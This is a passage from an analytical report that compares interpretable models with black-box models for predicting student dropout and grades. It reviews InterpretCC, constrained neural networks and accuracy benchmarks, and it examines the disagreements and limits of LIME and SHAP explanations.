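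The study measured teachers' preferences but didn't test their understanding. Nobody asked them to work out how a prediction would change if the student did something differently. They also didn't see explanations from LIME, SHAP or a small decision tree, so the study can't show that InterpretCC is better than the two approaches it is meant to replace.

### Is fidelity guaranteed?

In their 2023 article, Swamy and colleagues say InterpretCC aims to guarantee "with 100% certainty" that an explanation matches the model's behaviour. The 2024 version of the InterpretCC paper claims that a prediction was made "because and only because" of the categories named. The 2025 version gives a milder example, in which the model used two aspects of a student's behaviour and no others.

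Even the milder claim is too strong, because the gate uses every feature as input before it selects any. Suppose the gate at Lena's school selects only attendance for her, and the attendance expert puts her risk at 70%. If her tuition bill had been paid, the gate might have selected coursework instead, and the coursework expert might have put her risk at 45%. The unpaid bill would then have decided whether the school flagged her, although her explanation includes only attendance. Sullivan's test of changing an omitted feature and running the model again would reveal this, but the InterpretCC papers don't report such a test. The 2025 paper lists the fidelity of InterpretCC as "always 100", but that figure comes from how the researchers classify the design.

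In principle, the gate could make the whole prediction by itself. It could select attendance for every student it predicts will drop out, and the attendance expert could learn to output "high risk" whatever the student's attendance was. There is no evidence that this happened in the four courses, but the design doesn't prevent it. The researchers concede that explanations could be misleading in some cases and recommend human intervention when that happens.

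Rudin's complaint about incomplete explanations also applies here. According to the explanation for one student in the teacher study, the model had used only "proactivity", a group of two features, one for watching videos ahead of schedule and one for how late the student watches new ones. A graph compared the student's proactivity with that of average passing and failing students. From this, a teacher can see where the student stands, but not how the expert combined the two features or how much catching up would have changed the prediction. Like the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", the word "proactivity" could accompany a prediction of passing or failing.

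Swamy and colleagues made the gate a black box on purpose, to keep the explanations simple. In their view, users want to know which features the model used and how important each was, and knowing why the gate selected them wouldn't help anyone act. They add that a developer could build a readable gate. They defend the black-box experts only by saying that the explanation is at the level of features, so a black box behind it doesn't make the model less interpretable. Here they rely on their definition of interpretability and don't answer Rudin's complaint.

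Their answer about the gate is reasonable for a counsellor who needs a topic to raise with a student, but much weaker for a student who appeals. If the model based her prediction on quiz speed and her classmate's on watching videos, she can fairly ask why, and only an explanation of how the gate chose those features would answer her question. A scoring system avoids this problem because it applies the same items to everyone.

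The selection may also be less consistent than the 2023 article suggests. If the threshold is 0.7, a feature whose number rises from 0.69 to 0.71 from one week to the next would enter the explanation, even though the student has hardly changed.

Developers could make the experts readable by building them as small trees or additive models. Or they could calculate SHAP values for the selected features, and with only four or five features left, the calculation could be exact. But the values wouldn't explain why the gate selected those features, and the school would be using post-hoc explanations again.

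### A network that learns readable patterns

Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, avoid these problems by leaving nothing hidden in the finished model. Their network detects "gaming the system", or getting through exercises by guessing or by extracting answers from the software's hints. This behaviour is not a final outcome such as dropout, but a school could use it as an early sign that a student has stopped trying to learn.

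The data came from 59 students who used an algebra program for a school year. An expert had labelled 10,397 short sequences of their actions, 6.8% of them as gaming. Pinto and Paquette used the sequences that were five actions long. Yes-or-no features describe each action, for example whether the student asked for help or entered an answer similar to the last one.

The network learns patterns that cover three actions in a row, and it slides each pattern along the sequence to look for a match. In an ordinary network of this kind, a pattern is a grid of arbitrary decimals, and another layer of learned weights combines the results. Pinto and Paquette added four penalties to the usual measure of error during training:

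- One pushes every number w in a pattern towards 0 or 1. The penalty is |w² − w|, which is zero at 0 and 1 and reaches 0.25 halfway between them.
- One discourages patterns with many features per action.
- One allows each action to be only a request for help, a correct answer or an incorrect answer.
- One discourages combinations that can't occur, such as a feature of help requests together with a feature of answers.

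They also replaced the final layer with one that has no learned weights. The new layer flags a sequence if at least one pattern matches completely, meaning that every feature marked 1 in that pattern is present.

The result is a decision set with 132 rules. A person could apply it on paper, so fidelity is complete. In one explanation, for example, the student looked for the hint that gives away the answer, guessed wrong, then repeated an earlier attempt without reading the error message. In effect, Pinto and Paquette used a neural network to find a model of the kind Rudin recommends.

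They measured accuracy with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement with the expert's labels is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Model | Kappa on new sequences |
|---|---|
| Earlier machine-learning model | 0.218 |
| Constrained network, 132 patterns | 0.319 |
| Patterns written with an expert's help, 13 patterns | 0.330 |
| Machine-learning model with features based on the expert's reasoning | 0.376 |

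The constrained network did almost as well as the expert's patterns but worse than the best machine-learning model, which is harder to interpret. About two thirds of the constrained network's flags were wrong, and it missed more than half of the gaming. Pinto and Paquette don't report results for the same network without the constraints, so it is unknown how much the constraints reduce accuracy. The researchers plan to measure the effect of each constraint.

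They haven't tested readability on people either. They plan to ask participants to predict the network's output and to say which changes to a sequence would alter it. These are good tests, but the network may do poorly on them. Its patterns contain 12 features on average, compared with about 5 in the expert's, and none is identical to an expert pattern. Reading the whole model means checking nearly 1,600 conditions, compared with about 66 for the expert's. However, a teacher who wants to understand a single flag needs to read only the pattern that matched.

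The method is also hard to use. Training stalled under the constraints, so the researchers restarted it, for 50 rounds in all. These rounds produced 102,400 patterns, but only 210 were accurate enough and not redundant. The network also needed features that experts had already designed, which many schools won't have.

Other researchers use constrained networks only to discover rules. *Constrained Multimodal Neural Networks for Interpretable Adaptation Rule Extraction in Game-Based Learning* describes a network that was right 65% to 70% of the time. Its developers looked for relationships that were stable across 20 training runs, and they didn't use the network to make the final predictions.

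### Putting expert knowledge into the network

Hooshyar and colleagues favour neural-symbolic models, which they see as a way to combine the strengths of two older approaches, expert systems and deep networks. Expert systems reason through readable if-then rules, but the rules take a lot of work to write and handle uncertainty badly. Deep networks learn from data without such rules, but they may rely on coincidences in the data. Bayesian networks also combine expert knowledge with data and are readable, but they can be slow to compute and, according to Hooshyar's team, predict less well than deep networks.

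One common method is to build a rule into the network before training. For example, a developer could encode the rule that few logins and falling quiz scores indicate disengagement, and connect "disengagement" to the risk of failing. A teacher could then see the model's estimate of a student's disengagement and the initial rule behind it.

The rule may no longer describe the model after training. Training changes the strength of the connections, so the part labelled "disengagement" may come to respond mostly to something else, such as how early in the week a student logs in. A developer could prevent this by fixing the rule in place, but the network could not then correct a wrong rule. A developer could also extract new rules from the trained network, but someone would have to check their fidelity, as with any post-hoc explanation.

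Hooshyar's team argues, citing earlier studies, that built-in knowledge makes neural networks easier to interpret and better at predicting for new students. If so, a school would not have to give up accuracy to get a network it can interpret. To check this for its own students, the school would need to compare the same network with and without the built-in rules, then see whether teachers who know the rules can predict what the trained network will do.

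## Whether interpretable models predict students less accurately

On ordinary student records, such as grades, credits and attendance, black-box models usually predict a little better than interpretable models, and sometimes no better. Preparing the data well can often improve accuracy by more than this difference. But a school that picks a poor kind of interpretable model can lose several percentage points of accuracy.

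### Course grades and graduation

*Interpretable Models Do Not Compromise Accuracy or Fairness in Predicting College Success* (Kung and Yu, 2020) compared five types of model on 1,971 students in ten online introductory science and maths courses at a public university. The features covered family background, school and college grades, SAT scores, and clicks and time spent in the course software during the first two weeks. The models predicted whether a student's final course grade would be above the class median, and whether her grades over the following year would be. Kung and Yu trained each model on nine courses and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until every course had been the test course. Because the median splits a class in half, guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

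| Model | Course score | Next year's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 70.1% | 72.4% |
| Random forest | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| Support vector machine | 69.3% | 71.2% |
| Single decision tree | 66.7% | 71.4% |
| Naive Bayes | 65.9% | 64.4% |

Logistic regression came first on both, but its lead over the random forest was not statistically significant. A comparison with about 2,000 students could easily miss a real difference of a percentage point in either direction, so the result is best read as a tie.

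The single tree was 3.4 points behind logistic regression on course scores. If Kung and Yu grew it with a standard greedy algorithm, an optimised tree might recover a point or two. Naive Bayes, another simple model, treats every feature as separate evidence, and it was 8 points behind on next year's grades. The winning regression is less readable than Montana's because it includes clicks and time for each category of activity as well as the background features.

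The Education Next study covered 331,254 Virginia community college students, enough to detect small differences. With the same detailed features, linear regression reached an AUC of 0.88 and XGBoost, a program for building boosted trees, reached 0.90. At a college with 33,000 students, linear regression would correctly predict whether 27,119 of them (82%) graduate. XGBoost would predict 681 more students correctly, and a recurrent neural network, which processes a student's terms in order, would predict 287 more. Logistic regression fell between XGBoost and the recurrent network, so XGBoost's lead over it was at most 394 students, or 1.2% of the total.

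Only 34% of the Virginia students graduated, so a model that predicted that no one would graduate would be right about roughly 21,800 of the 33,000. Linear regression makes about 5,300 more correct predictions than that model, and XGBoost makes 681 more than linear regression.

Whether 681 extra correct predictions is a lot depends on what they cost. XGBoost is free. A vendor that charged $300,000 a year for an equally good model would be charging about $440 for each extra correct prediction, and some of those would be for students who were going to graduate anyway. A college with its own analyst could get the same gain by paying for the analyst's time, plus whatever it loses by using a model that its advisers can't read.

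### Better data or a better model

Changes to the data raised the AUC of the Virginia linear regression from 0.76 to 0.88, six times the gain from switching to XGBoost. Part of the improvement came from truncating the training records. Without truncation, a model would be trained on complete college records but used to make predictions for students only a term or two into college.

The rest came from better features. The team added grades and credits for each term, how demanding the courses were, whether a student's results were rising or falling, and whether she had also enrolled at another college. Hooshyar and colleagues said many models miss trends like these, but even a linear regression could use them once the Virginia analysts had built them as features.

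The study also provides some support for complex models. A college could still get strong predictions from basic features alone, such as overall grade average and number of courses completed, but it needed a more sophisticated model. A complex model can therefore replace some of an analyst's work. This is an advantage for a college that has nobody to build features, although such a college may also lack staff who would notice when the model goes wrong.

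Settings can matter as much as features. *A Multi-level Analysis of Factors Associated with Student Performance* (2025), which used Brazilian national test data, reports an AUC of 0.967 for a random forest and 0.683 for XGBoost, on a test set of almost 1.3 million records. Both models are large collections of trees, and the researchers ran XGBoost on its default settings. Had they also fitted a logistic regression with an AUC of 0.75, it would have looked excellent beside one black box and hopeless beside the other. (The forest was right about 99.98% of its training records and 90.2% of new ones, so it had also memorised a good deal.)

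Sometimes a linear model is the most accurate. In *Explainable AI and Machine Learning for Exam-based Student Evaluation* (2025), the best model for predicting students' cumulative grade average was ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The researchers then explained its predictions with SHAP and LIME, although they could have read the weights directly.

### Predicting grades six years ahead

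A single team comparing methods may favour one or tune it more carefully than the others. The Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), reduced this problem by having 160 teams analyse the same data. The teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 American families, collected from a child's birth to age 9. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, and they had to predict the same outcomes for the other families.

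The children reported their own grades in English, history, maths and science, which were averaged on a scale from 1 to 4. According to *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), the best entry reached an R² of 0.19. R² is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 for perfect predictions. At 0.19, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was only 10% smaller than it would have been from guessing the average grade for every child.

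Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues (2018) describe their winning entry for grades in *Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge*. They removed variables that hardly varied, filled in missing answers, selected the most informative features and combined the predictions of a random forest, boosted trees and a penalised linear regression. The organisers' benchmark was a linear regression with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus a measure from age 9 of the outcome or something close to it. The winning entries were only somewhat better than this benchmark, and many other entries were worse.

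All the teams also tended to make errors on the same children, especially those with unusually high or low grades. This is a problem for early warning systems, which are meant to find students with unusually low grades.

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (October 2026), Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues extended the test to 484 outcomes from the same survey, including suspension from school and taking honours courses. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, chose the best on one part of the data and scored it on another. The median R² was 0.03. Their benchmark was a regression with one automatically selected feature. The chosen model's R² was higher than the benchmark's by a median of 0.01, and the benchmark did better for 31% of the outcomes.

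For the most predictable tenth of the outcomes, the median lead was 0.06, which is harder to dismiss. But Cantrell and colleagues traced one of the largest leads to a weak benchmark. The chosen model predicted height at 15 with an R² of 0.62, compared with 0.33 for the benchmark, which used only the child's sex. When the researchers added the child's height percentile at age 9 to the benchmark, this two-feature regression also reached 0.62.

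The survey is a hard test for any model. Schools usually predict months ahead rather than six years, know how often a student came to class last week, and may have data on far more students. Early warning systems could therefore still work, even though the R² values here are near zero. These values are consistent with Rudin's argument that noisy outcomes favour simple models.

### Recent results on student records

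The newer studies mostly show small gaps too. With two weeks of data on 22,437 students at the Open University, a British distance-learning university, boosted trees reached an AUC of 0.789 and logistic regression 0.783. Completed assessments and activity in the course software were the most important features. The test was fairly strict because the models were trained on earlier runs of the courses and predicted the results of later ones, as they would have to in practice.

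*A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (da Silva, Eicher and Longo, 2026) reports a larger gap. It used 32,593 enrolments at the same university to predict when, not just whether, students would withdraw. Models for this task are called survival models because medical researchers developed many of them to study how long patients live. Nine of the models used students' backgrounds and three summaries of their clicks in the first four weeks. The measure was concordance, which is similar to AUC but also rewards a model for ranking earlier dropouts above later ones.

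| Model | Type | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| Random survival forest | Many trees | 0.674 |
| Gradient-boosted Cox | Many trees | 0.662 |
| DeepSurv | Neural network | 0.662 |
| Neural-MTLR | Neural network | 0.657 |
| Cox regression | One weight per feature | 0.651 |
| DeepHit | Neural network | 0.584 |
| XGBoost AFT | Many trees | 0.577 |

The table leaves out two other statistical models, which scored 0.643 and 0.613. The forest beat the Cox regression by 0.022, which is probably more than luck, since the 95% ranges for the two models barely touch. But the more complex models weren't always more accurate, and two of the six machine-learning models did much worse than the regression.

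The Cox regression was also at a disadvantage because it assumes that a feature multiplies the risk of withdrawal by the same factor in every week of the course. A check suggested that this was false for 10 of the model's 38 inputs. A readable model that let the effects change over time might have come closer to the forest's accuracy, but da Silva and colleagues didn't try one.

They also checked whether the predicted risks matched actual withdrawal rates, so that about 30 of every 100 students with a predicted risk of 30% withdraw. At week 10, the forest's predictions were off by 1.2 percentage points on average and the Cox regression's by 3.9. By week 30, the regression was slightly better, at 1.1 points compared with 1.4. A counsellor who reads the percentage itself may care more about this accuracy than about the ranking.

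Five other models in the benchmark updated their predictions every week. All five had a concordance of about 0.50, which is no better than chance, so the near tie between the simple and complex ones is not evidence for simple models.

### The models that researchers haven't compared

Most of these comparisons use some form of linear model as the interpretable option. Rudin prefers additive models and optimised trees, for which there is much less evidence from student data. *Automatic Piecewise Linear Regression for Predicting Student Learning Satisfaction* (2025) describes the trade-off between performance and interpretability as widely known, but also notes that researchers have made little effort to apply interpretable models such as the explainable boosting machine to education data. Additive models can fit curved relationships that logistic regression misses, so the existing studies may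 overstate how much accuracy a school loses by choosing an interpretable model.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model with a smooth curve for each feature. The paper describes the difference as a real loss of accuracy and as some evidence against Rudin. The data were not student records, but the gap of 0.017 is close to the one found in Virginia. Such results are consistent with Rudin's claim that readable models often match black boxes, but not with a claim that they always do.

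Black boxes have also improved since Rudin's paper. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on many tables, most of them artificial. Given a school's past records and data on its new students, it predicts the new students' outcomes without further training. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025) reports that the best-known one, TabPFN, beat all earlier methods by a wide margin on datasets of up to 10,000 records. The original TabPFN could handle about 1,000 records, but *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists a limit of a million for the latest version, enough for every student in the Virginia study.

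Pretrained networks could matter most for small schools. *When Data Is Scarce*, by van Leeuwen and van Erp, found that these networks outperformed regression and tree-based methods on samples of fewer than 500, across a range of standard datasets. Flexible models usually fit random patterns in so few records, but pretrained networks largely avoid that problem.

*Towards efficient student performance prediction with TabPFN* reports the one direct test on students. The model predicted correctly for 92.4% of students in a maths dataset and 95.5% in a Portuguese-language dataset, ahead of a range of older methods. However, SHAP showed that the students' earlier grades were among the main influences. Final results are fairly easy to predict from grades earlier in the year, and a counsellor could make a good guess without any software. An early warning system is most useful before those grades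 exist.

*Investigating the Efficacy and Interpretability of ML Classifiers for Student Performance Prediction* (2026) examined this problem using records from two Portuguese secondary schools, with 394 students in maths and 649 in Portuguese. The researchers split the records into training and test sets 50 times, because a single split of so few students can make one method look better by chance. Several algorithms predicted well and still found useful patterns after the researchers removed the two dominant features. With 394 students, a lead of one percentage point is about four students, so a ranking of models based on one split may be unreliable for a school this size.

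No one has compared TabPFN with an explainable boosting machine on records that predate students' first grades, so the size of TabPFN's advantage for early warning is unknown. Cantrell and colleagues also regard TabPFN's performance on their survey as an open question.

### Clicks, essays and answer histories

Complex models are most likely to be more accurate than interpretable ones on data that doesn't start out as a table of meaningful columns, such as essays, forum posts and long sequences of clicks in learning software.

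*Beyond classical and contemporary models* (2025) describes how models that use click data moved from boosted trees, which became the standard after a 2015 competition on predicting dropout from online courses, to networks that read events in order. Early networks caught more of the dropouts in weekly records. A later one used a transformer, which can relate any event to any earlier one, and reportedly scored 0.84 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall, on data from 40,000 students. But a high score for a sequence network doesn't show that a regression with well-chosen summaries of the same clicks would do much worse.

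The available comparisons suggest that good features can provide much of the accuracy gained from a more complex model. In Virginia, where the analysts had already built features for changes over time, the recurrent network did worse than XGBoost, which doesn't process the terms in order. At the Open University, logistic regression scored 0.006 lower than boosted trees once the features included assessments as well as clicks. The gap was wider in da Silva's benchmark, whose only behavioural data were three totals and averages of early clicks, though the two studies predicted different outcomes. In Pinto and Paquette's data on students who game an algebra program, a machine-learning model with features based on an expert's reasoning did better than the network that found its own patterns.

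This evidence doesn't settle whether interpretable models predict less accurately from very long sequences. A community college student has perhaps a dozen terms, and an analyst can think of most of the ways they might matter. That is much harder with the thousands of clicks a student in an online course can produce.

Text is harder to turn into columns. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reports that predictions of people's cognitive ability and education from essays they had written were about as good as those from genetic data or expert assessments, or better. A readable model could use an essay's length, range of vocabulary and number of spelling mistakes, but it would miss most of what the student wrote. The people in the sample were all born in Britain in 1958, so the accuracy might be different for today's students.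 The researchers also say they can't yet explain what in the essays makes the predictions work, so it's unclear what an adviser should do with one.

Knowledge tracing means predicting whether a student will answer the next question correctly from all her previous answers. A neural network looks promising for this task because the order of the answers matters, skills build on one another and students forget. But interpretability usually matters less here, because the software uses the prediction to choose the next exercise, and a bad choice wastes only a few minutes of the student's time. A school would need a better justification than accuracy on the next question to use the same network to place her in a remedial class.

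### Equal accuracy, different students

Two models can be almost equally accurate and still lead a college to help different students. Among the Virginia students whom linear regression rated as high risk, XGBoost gave only 60% the same rating. Suppose a college with 33,000 students has enough advisers to call the tenth at highest risk, or 3,300 students. If the two models' lists overlap by 60%, 1,980 students are on both lists, and another 2,640 get a call under only one of the models.

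The simpler models ranked students more similarly. Of the students in the riskiest tenth under linear regression, 86% were also there under logistic regression, whereas the recurrent neural network put half of the students in the random forest's riskiest tenth in a different tenth. Colleges that prefer to help students at moderate risk would find that the models differ even more. For every pair of models, fewer than 70% of the students whom one model put in the third tenth were also there under the other.

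Models with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.90 can flag different students partly because the outcome is so common. About 660 of every 1,000 Virginia students didn't graduate, so a college with 1,000 such students and time to call 100 of them could draw up six lists that share no names and include only students who won't graduate. The AUC doesn't depend on how a model ranks those 660 students against each other. In a high school where 40 of 1,000 students drop out, two models that each identify most of the 40 have to agree on many of them, although they can still wrongly flag different students.

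Small differences in scores also matter, because if hundreds of students have predicted risks within a point or two of the cut-off, a slight change in one feature's weight moves many of them across it. The complex models in Virginia were also more sensitive to which features and which students the analysts included. Refitting XGBoost every year might therefore change a college's list of at-risk students more than changes in the students themselves would justify.

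The Fragile Families results don't contradict this, even though the teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. Salganik and colleagues measured how far apart the predictions were, not whether they ranked students in the same order. Nearly all the predictions were close to the average grade, so they were necessarily close to one another. If one model predicts grades of 2.8 for Ana and 2.9 for Ben, and another predicts 2.9 and 2.8, the predictions differ by only a tenth of a point for each student but rank the two in opposite order of need.

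*Bringing Transparency to Predictive Analytics*, the working paper by Bird, Castleman and colleagues behind the Education Next article, emphasizes both that the simplest and most complex models perform about equally well and that they rank students quite differently. The first finding supports Rudin's position. On records like Virginia's, a college loses at most a couple of percentage points by using a model its advisers can read, and it can often gain more than that by improving the features.

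The second shows that when the Rashomon set is large, whether Lena gets a call depends partly on which model her school picked, even if her counsellor can read that model.

The 681 extra correct predictions and TabPFN's results on small samples are fair arguments for a black box with explanations when the gain holds on the school's own data. But a college that calls only the riskiest tenth of its students should check whether the black box identifies those students better, because the extra correct predictions may mostly involve students at medium risk, whom it wouldn't call anyway. Even a perfectly faithful SHAP explanation accounts for only one model's choice, so it doesn't show a counsellor that 40% of the list might be different under another model.

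The case for interpretable neural networks is weakest on tables of grades and credits, where even an ordinary recurrent network was little more accurate than linear regression, and InterpretCC's tests didn't include a regression. Interpretable networks are most likely to help with long click histories.

A college could fit a second model alongside the one it prefers and compare the two lists of students before advisers start calling. The students on both lists are probably the best ones to call in the first week. For students on only one list, the judgment of an instructor who has seen them in class may be more reliable than either model's prediction.

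## Whether post-hoc explanations describe the model truthfully

A college that explains a black box's predictions with LIME and then with SHAP will often get two different lists of important features. Both lists may be right if the two methods measure different things. But random sampling may have made one of the estimates unreliable, or one list may misstate what the model does, for example by leaving out a feature that decided the prediction. The college needs to know which of these has happened, because running the explainer for longer fixes only an unreliable estimate.

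### Five explainers on five online courses

The main comparison on student data is the 2022 experiment by Swamy and colleagues. They used records of 75,992 students from five online courses that EPFL, a Swiss university, ran between 2013 and 2015. A logistic regression on the first two weeks' grades identified most of those who would fail, so the team removed these students and kept the other 19,805. For each course they trained a neural network that processes the weekly data forwards and backwards. With 42 measures of behaviour per week, a ten-week course had 420 inputs per student. Using data from the whole course, the networks achieved a balanced accuracy above 90%.

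The team then explained the predictions for 100 students per course, half of whom had passed. They chose students across the whole range of predicted probabilities, so the sample included predictions that were confident and right, confident and wrong, or uncertain. A larger sample wasn't practical because the counterfactual methods took about 30 minutes per student.

The five explainers were LIME, two versions of SHAP, DiCE and the Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM). In this experiment, CEM looked for what had to stay absent from a student's record for the prediction to remain the same. The team converted every result into an importance score between 0 and 1 for each feature in each week, ignoring whether the feature had raised or lowered the prediction.

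In a signal-processing course, the five methods' top-five lists contained 13 different features. LIME gave high scores to only a few features, all from the second half of the course. CEM also picked out behaviour in the first weeks, and it was the only method to highlight clicks on quiz problems. A counsellor using the LIME results would ask a student about the last few weeks, while one using the CEM results might ask how the course had started.

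Swamy's team compared the explainers across all five courses with three measures. Spearman's rank correlation depends only on the order of the features. It is 1 if two explainers rank them identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

The Jensen–Shannon distance looks at the size of the scores. It treats each explainer's scores as shares of a total, p and q, and compares both with their average, m:

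distance = √[½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)]

The Jensen-Shannon distance between two explainers' feature importances, calculated with base-2 logarithms, runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares that don't overlap. Suppose one explainer divides the importance of three features as 50%, 30% and 20%, and another as 90%, 6% and 4%. Both put the features in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, but their distance is 0.38.

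Principal component analysis, the third measure, condenses hundreds of scores into two numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible, so each explainer on each course becomes one point on a graph. The points clustered by explainer rather than by course. The two versions of SHAP nearly overlapped and DiCE was close to them, while LIME was far from the rest. LIME was also the outlier on the other two measures. Swamy and colleagues concluded that the choice of explainer influenced the importance scores much more than the course did.

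This result is worrying because a course on signal processing and one on African cities had different students and separately trained networks. If the scores mainly reflected the networks, the course should have mattered more. But all five networks had the same design and the same kinds of input, so they may have relied on similar behaviour. LIME is also designed to concentrate on a few features, which increases its distance from the other methods even when they agree on the order. Rank correlation avoids this, but with 420 inputs it mostly compares the order of features that hardly matter.

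The two SHAP versions estimate the same quantity by different sampling schemes, so their close agreement suggests that sampling error was small. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain the much larger gap between SHAP and LIME.

### A test against the curriculum

None of these measures shows which explainer described the network correctly. To get some outside evidence, the team used the instructor's map of which skills in the signal-processing course depend on earlier ones. The week 5 assignment required material from weeks 3 and 4, and the week 9 assignment required material from weeks 5 and 6. The team trained new networks to predict whether a student would do better than average on each assignment, then checked whether LIME, SHAP and CEM gave high scores to behaviour in the prerequisite weeks.

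For week 5, LIME, SHAP and CEM all gave weight to how students had worked on the quizzes in week 4. For week 9, LIME missed the prerequisite weeks and gave more weight to weeks 7 to 9. SHAP gave somewhat higher scores to quiz behaviour in week 6, and CEM gave medium scores to the time spent on videos in weeks 5 and 6.

The success in week 5 is weak evidence, since the prerequisite, week 4, is also the week before. An explainer that always favoured recent behaviour would have passed that test and failed the one for week 9, as LIME did. But LIME's failure doesn't prove that it made an error. The network's inputs measured behaviour, not what students had learned, so it may have made its predictions without using the prerequisite weeks, in which case LIME described it correctly. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest repeating the comparison on transparent models, where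 the true importance of each feature is known.

### Correct answers to different questions

Explainers can disagree even when the model is transparent. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, tested six explainers on several kinds of model, including logistic regression, using records of 4,937 criminal defendants and 1,000 loan applicants. They used enough samples for the results to stabilize, so random error can't explain much of the disagreement.

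For example, suppose a simple linear model adds 2 percentage points of risk for each absence and 10 for each failed course. Omar has 10 absences and one failed course, while the average student has 9 absences and 0.2 failed courses.

| Question | Absences | Failed courses |
|---|---|---|
| How much would one more add to Omar's risk? | 2 | 10 |
| How much does his total add, compared with having none? | 20 | 10 |
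| How much does his total add, compared with the average student's? | 2 | 8 |

Absences matter more in the second row, and failed courses matter more in the other two. All six numbers are correct. Explainers based on the model's gradient, the slope of its output, can give the first row. Multiplying the gradient by the student's values gives the second, and SHAP gives the third. Integrated Gradients, also popular, gives the second row too if it compares Omar with a student who has zeros for everything. In the defendants' data, Krishna's team found that Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, and that both consistently disagreed with the plain gradient.

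The 25 data scientists Krishna's team interviewed seem to know about part of this problem. Twenty-one had often seen explainers disagree, and 24 thought importance scores from different methods were not directly comparable. They instead looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. By that standard, the Jensen–Shannon distances in the online courses exaggerate the disagreement that matters to users. The table shows that the order can also differ for legitimate reasons.

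### What SHAP can't tell a counsellor

Counsellors often want to know whether a change in a student's behaviour would lower the predicted risk. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP may be no better than random guessing for this purpose. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- Completeness: the values add up to the difference between the student's prediction and the average prediction.
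- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate effects, each feature's value depends only on that feature's own effect.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the model can take many shapes, as a neural network can, and that the comparison group includes students unlike the one in question. Under these conditions, any rule for inferring the model's behaviour from the feature's value satisfies

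specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the lowest chance of a correct answer across all models that behave in a given way, and specificity is the lowest chance across all models that don't. For example, if a counsellor's rule guarantees a 70% chance of recognising models in which better attendance lowers the risk, it can't guarantee more than a 30% chance of recognising models in which it doesn't. She could do equally well by ignoring the SHAP value and answering "it helps" at random 70% of the time.

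The proof shows that any SHAP value for a student is compatible with any model behaviour near that student. For example, a model that uses only attendance might predict a 40% risk for Maya, who attends 80% of classes. If the average predicted risk is 30%, her SHAP value is +10. At one school, the predicted risk might fall to 25% at 90% attendance, while at another it might stay at 40% until attendance reaches 95%. Maya's SHAP value is +10 at both schools as long as the average is 30%. Bordt and von Luxburg showed that plotting many students' SHAP values would reveal how predicted risk changes with attendance at each school, but a counsellor can't work this out from Maya's value alone.

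Theorems about all possible models can overstate how poorly explanations work on real ones, so Bilodeau's team also ran experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They trained ten neural networks per dataset and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output. LIME and the gradient methods could do better on simple tables. LIME disagreed with the other methods on the online courses, and these results are a reason not to assume that the method that disagrees is wrong.

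SHAP's calculations are correct in these cases. Maya's +10 correctly describes how her prediction compares with the average, but it shouldn't be read as a forecast of what better attendance would do. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what the user wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For Maya, an analyst could raise attendance one percentage point at a time from 80% to 100% and record the 20 new predictions. This takes little computing and requires no explainer.

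### Results that change on a second run

LIME's explanations can change with the random sample it uses, a weakness *NeuroRule* (2026) also notes. A counsellor who sees "absences" at the top of an explanation can't tell whether it would still be there if LIME ran again.

An analyst can check for sampling error by running the explainer 20 times on the same student with different random samples. If absences rank as the most important factor in 19 of the runs, sampling error isn't a serious problem for that student. If absences and grades each rank first in about half, the software should show them as tied or use a larger sample. Sampling error typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many altered records.

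For random forests, XGBoost and other tree models, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the structure of the trees to calculate Shapley values exactly, without sampling groups of features. This is a good answer to the complaint about instability, and it covers many of the black boxes that predict student outcomes from tables. TreeSHAP doesn't apply to the recurrent networks in the online-course experiment.

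Even exact SHAP values depend on how the software fills in unknown features. For example, half of a college's students might log in regularly and submit their assignments, while the other half do neither. The college's model uses only logins, and gives the first group a 20% risk and the second a 60% risk. A student in the second group is therefore 20 points above the average, and SHAP divides those points between logins and assignments. If the software fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones, logins get +20 and assignments get 0. If it uses only students who share the known features, each gets +10, because knowing that a student doesn't submit assignments also reveals that she doesn't log in regularly.

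Both calculations are exact, but only the first describes what the model uses. The second describes what we can infer about the prediction from each fact. A college that wants to explain the model should therefore ask its analyst which version the software calculates and whether it does so exactly.

Stability checks have the same limitation. LIME's weights for Lena changed with the size of the neighbourhood, and repeated runs at a single size would not have revealed this.

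### Explanations that misstate the model

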